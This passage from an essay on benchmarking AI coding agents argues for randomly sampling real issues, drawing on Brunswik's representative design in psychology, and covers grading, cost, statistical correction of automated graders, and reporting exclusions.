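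Nobody can be sure an issue is impossible without investigating it, so a person or a language model sorts the issues by a quick guess. Wrong guesses make the result less precise but don't bias it, because the weights depend only on each issue's chance of being drawn.

Some failures are so rare that a sample may contain none. If an agent never deletes the wrong file in *n* independent tasks, its true rate of doing so could still be as high as about 3/*n*. This "rule of three" comes from finding the rate *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

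(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

With 385 tasks, the limit is about 0.8%, or eight wrong deletions per thousand requests. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 tasks without a failure.

### Brunswik's representative design

Psychologists argued about the same problem in the 1940s. Egon Brunswik noticed that experimenters chose carefully which people to test but generalized freely from whatever tasks they had set up in the laboratory, which he called a double standard. His student Kenneth Hammond writes in *Representative Design* (Hammond, 1998) that researchers may generalize only to the circumstances or objects they have sampled.

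Brunswik's remedy, representative design, was to draw the situations from people's ordinary surroundings, preferably at random. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes his study of how well people judge size. Over four weeks, an experimenter periodically followed a student through her daily routine, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. This gave 180 situations that the experimenter had not picked.

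Research on overconfidence later showed how much the choice of tasks can matter. Many studies had found that people are too confident in their answers to general-knowledge questions. In 1991, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting drew questions about German cities at random, and the overconfidence disappeared. People got 71.7% right, and their average confidence was 70.8%. On a set of selected questions, they got 52.9% right with an average confidence of 66.7%. A review of 130 data sets found the same pattern. Gigerenzer and his colleagues suspected that experimenters had favoured questions in which the obvious clue points to the wrong answer.

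But representative sampling doesn't always change the result. Dhami and colleagues also found nine studies that compared people's judgments on representative and unrepresentative cases. Six reported differences and three did not. In one of the six, livestock experts seemed to use at least nine pieces of information when they rated pigs from invented descriptions, but fewer than three when they rated pigs from photographs.

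Most of Brunswik's contemporaries ignored or rejected his method, and even researchers who considered themselves his followers often failed to apply it. Ernest Hilgard thought it no more foolproof than ordinary experiments. Brunswik himself, in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956), called the method a "formidable task in practice" and expected hybrids with ordinary experiments to become more common. Björkman later proposed samples that deliberately favour the situations most important to people, much as benchmark builders do when they favour valuable or difficult work.

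Hammond reported two main objections from experimenters: that sampling situations can't be done, and that they don't want to generalize beyond the laboratory. He answered the first by saying that recordings and computer screens were making real conditions easier to reproduce. This applies even better to software issues, which are already digital records. He saw an impasse on the second and asked authors to make their position clear. A benchmark builder who only wants to compare models on a fixed set of tasks can reasonably decline to generalize, but then nobody should quote the score as a success rate for real work.

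A harder problem is which population to sample. In *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, Hoffrage and Hertwig show that different choices can lead to different conclusions. An agent might handle 59% of all issues correctly but 75% of those that a maintainer would give it. Both figures could be right, and random sampling doesn't determine which one the builder should report. In *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics*, Hogarth (2005) adds that the participants have to be representative as well as the situations. A claim about a model in general would therefore require testing it with several kinds of agent software around it.

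### Grading issues after people have settled them

Nobody can grade a fix for a bug that no one understands yet, so a builder can sample open issues now and grade the agents' work later, once people have settled the issues. The agents run soon after the sampling, before a solution exists that could leak into their training data. The builder then seals their work until people have recorded the right outcome. Although the agents run first, people still decide the outcome without seeing what any agent did.

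Many issues would not take long to resolve. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* gives median resolution times of 0.82 days for OpenCode and 10.84 days for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. But OpenCode had closed only 54.0% of its issues. Counting the other 46% as undecided would make the range for that project 46 points wide, so the builder would have to pay people to investigate many of those issues. Closed issues may not be settled either. In December 2025, maintainers and automated programs closed 5,951 issues for the code editor VS Code in a clean-up of old reports. Somebody would have to read why each issue in the sample was closed.

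*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries a version of delayed grading on 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Language models screen the proposed answers to rule out wrong ones, and people check the rest on a public platform. The best model passed the screening on 15% of the questions, and people have confirmed that some of those answers are correct.

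These questions are far from a random sample. Nie and colleagues began with about 3 million unanswered questions and filtered them by age, views and votes, which left 33,916. Language models then kept the 7,685 they judged clear, difficult, objective and solvable in principle, and human reviewers cut these to 500. The project therefore supports the idea of grading later, but it does not yet show that this would work for a random sample, which would include vague and impossible requests.

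### Impossible requests, private data and cost

The builder needs only a judgment of what a competent person should do with the information available, not proof that a request is impossible. Such proof is often hard to get, since a failed search may only mean that nobody looked in the right place. Two experts could each spend up to four hours on the issue and record "decline" if both can name the obstacle, such as a log file that nobody kept. If they run out of time without finding one, the issue stays undecided and widens the range. This is only a proposal, and existing benchmarks mostly avoid the difficulty by making solvable tasks impossible on purpose.

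A company that must keep its users' requests private can still draw a random sample from its own logs, have staff grade it and publish the method and results. Companies already use such samples for other purposes. Kawano and colleagues report that Pinterest uses a daily random sample to estimate how much of its content breaks its rules. They also warn that the conversations human reviewers see are often ones that somebody complained about or flagged, so they don't represent the rest well.

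Human work is the largest expense. OpenAI's annotators spent an estimated 27 minutes on each label for SWE-bench Verified. At that pace, recording outcomes for 730 tasks with three people per task would take nearly 1,000 hours. Working out the right outcome presumably takes longer than judging whether a description is clear, but the builder can reuse the record for every agent. Running the agents is cheaper, with Ndzomga giving a median of $3.26 in model fees per SWE-bench Verified task, or about $2,400 for 730 tasks. The most expensive agent cost $32 per task.

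People also have to grade each agent's work, but they don't have to grade all of it. A language model can grade every attempt, and people can grade a random part to correct its errors:

estimate = machine average on all attempts + average of (human grade − machine grade) on the random part

Suppose an automated grader passes 70% of 2,000 attempts. On a random sample of 385 of them, it passes 71% and human graders pass 60%. Subtracting the 11-point difference from 70% gives an estimated pass rate of 59%. This method works even if the automated grader is lenient. Kawano and colleagues tested refinements of it on a benchmark and on agent traffic that people had graded in full. Their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

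### Telling the best agents apart

Random samples include tasks that all good agents pass or all fail, so they often separate the best agents less well than Ndzomga's tasks of medium difficulty. But selected tasks preserve agents' rankings better than their scores. In tests with software not used to choose the tasks, the best selection methods kept a rank correlation of at least 0.90 but explained only 65% of the variation in agents' scores on the full benchmark. A builder could therefore use a selected set to rank agents and a random sample to estimate how often they succeed.

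Giving every agent the same random tasks also reduces the margin of error when comparing their scores. If two agents have similar scores and get different results on 10% of 385 shared tasks, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is about three points. It would be about seven if each agent had its own random sample of 385 tasks and a pass rate near 50%. Kawano and colleagues cite a study in which reliably ranking two similar models took so many tasks that random selection did about as well as more elaborate methods. Researchers have tried these comparisons only on subsets of existing benchmarks, so the results don't show how well a random sample of open issues would distinguish between agents.

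### Reporting every exclusion

A benchmark builder who can't draw a random sample can still report each reason for excluding tasks and how many tasks it removed. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers to justify how they chose a benchmark's problems and, without a probability sample, to discuss how far their conclusions generalize. SWE-bench's filter counts and the Terminal-Bench 3 record of rejected submissions already provide much of this information.

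*Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026), a comparison of programs that decide which model should handle a request, includes a table listing the eligible tasks, the number chosen, the selection method and the exclusions for each of four benchmarks. For WebArena, 367 of the 812 tasks were eligible, and the researchers took the first 100 in order and dropped none afterwards. The sample was not random, and they state that their results do not generalize to all of WebArena.

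With such counts, a builder can limit the claim to the kind of issues the benchmark covers. Suppose a conventional benchmark starts from the same 6,000 issues and keeps 120. If an agent solves 80% of those 120, the builder can write that the agent solved 80% of clearly described issues with a merged and tested fix, and that such issues made up 2% of those filed.

Benchmark papers often omit even simpler facts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began their audit because they could not work out which of two SWE-bench Verified scores to cite. The scores were for nominally the same model but differed by around ten points. They rated twelve papers from 0 to 1 on how fully each disclosed the benchmark's version and subset, the software around the model, the model's settings, the cost and the types of failure. The eight agent papers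 averaged 0.38, and four papers on older, simpler benchmarks averaged 0.66. These averages are rough because a single auditor did all the scoring. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also describe "silent subsetting", in which researchers run only part of a benchmark without saying so or explaining how they chose it.

None of the five fields covers how builders excluded tasks. The SWE-bench paper scored only 0.20, although it reports how many pull requests passed its main filters. Exclusion counts would be easy to add, because a pipeline can save the number of tasks left after each step. Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend this kind of automatic record for their five fields.

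In *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) want builders to state which work activity a task represents, in what setting the agent does it and which product the graders score. In one GDPval task, the model has to design a tool for assessing the risk of applicants for federal grants. Hua and colleagues read a good result as evidence that the model can produce a specified compliance document from a fixed prompt, but not that it can administer grants, because nobody uses the tool in an actual grant review. Their method doesn't cover task sampling, so builders who follow it would still need to report what their benchmark excludes.

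### Who should draw the sample

The companies with the best lists of requests also have the most to gain from a high score, so outsiders would have to trust them not to leave out awkward tasks. University researchers have less to gain but mostly see only public data. A bank choosing between agents has good reason to want an accurate score, but that score would apply only to the bank's own work.

One solution, also only a proposal, would be to divide the job between the developer and outsiders. The developer would freeze its list of requests and publish a digital fingerprint, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the list. An outside body would then draw a random sample using a seed from a public lottery held after that date, so neither side could choose a favourable sample. People independent of both would record the right outcomes and grade the agents. The developer could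 still leave requests off the list before freezing it, so an auditor would have to compare the list with the developer's total traffic.

Public projects are an easier place to start, because anyone can save a copy of the month's issues and repeat the draw. The builder could draw a new sample every month, which would limit leaks and keep up with changes in what people ask for. To tell whether a higher score came from a better agent or from easier issues that month, the builder would have to run some older agents on the new issues too.
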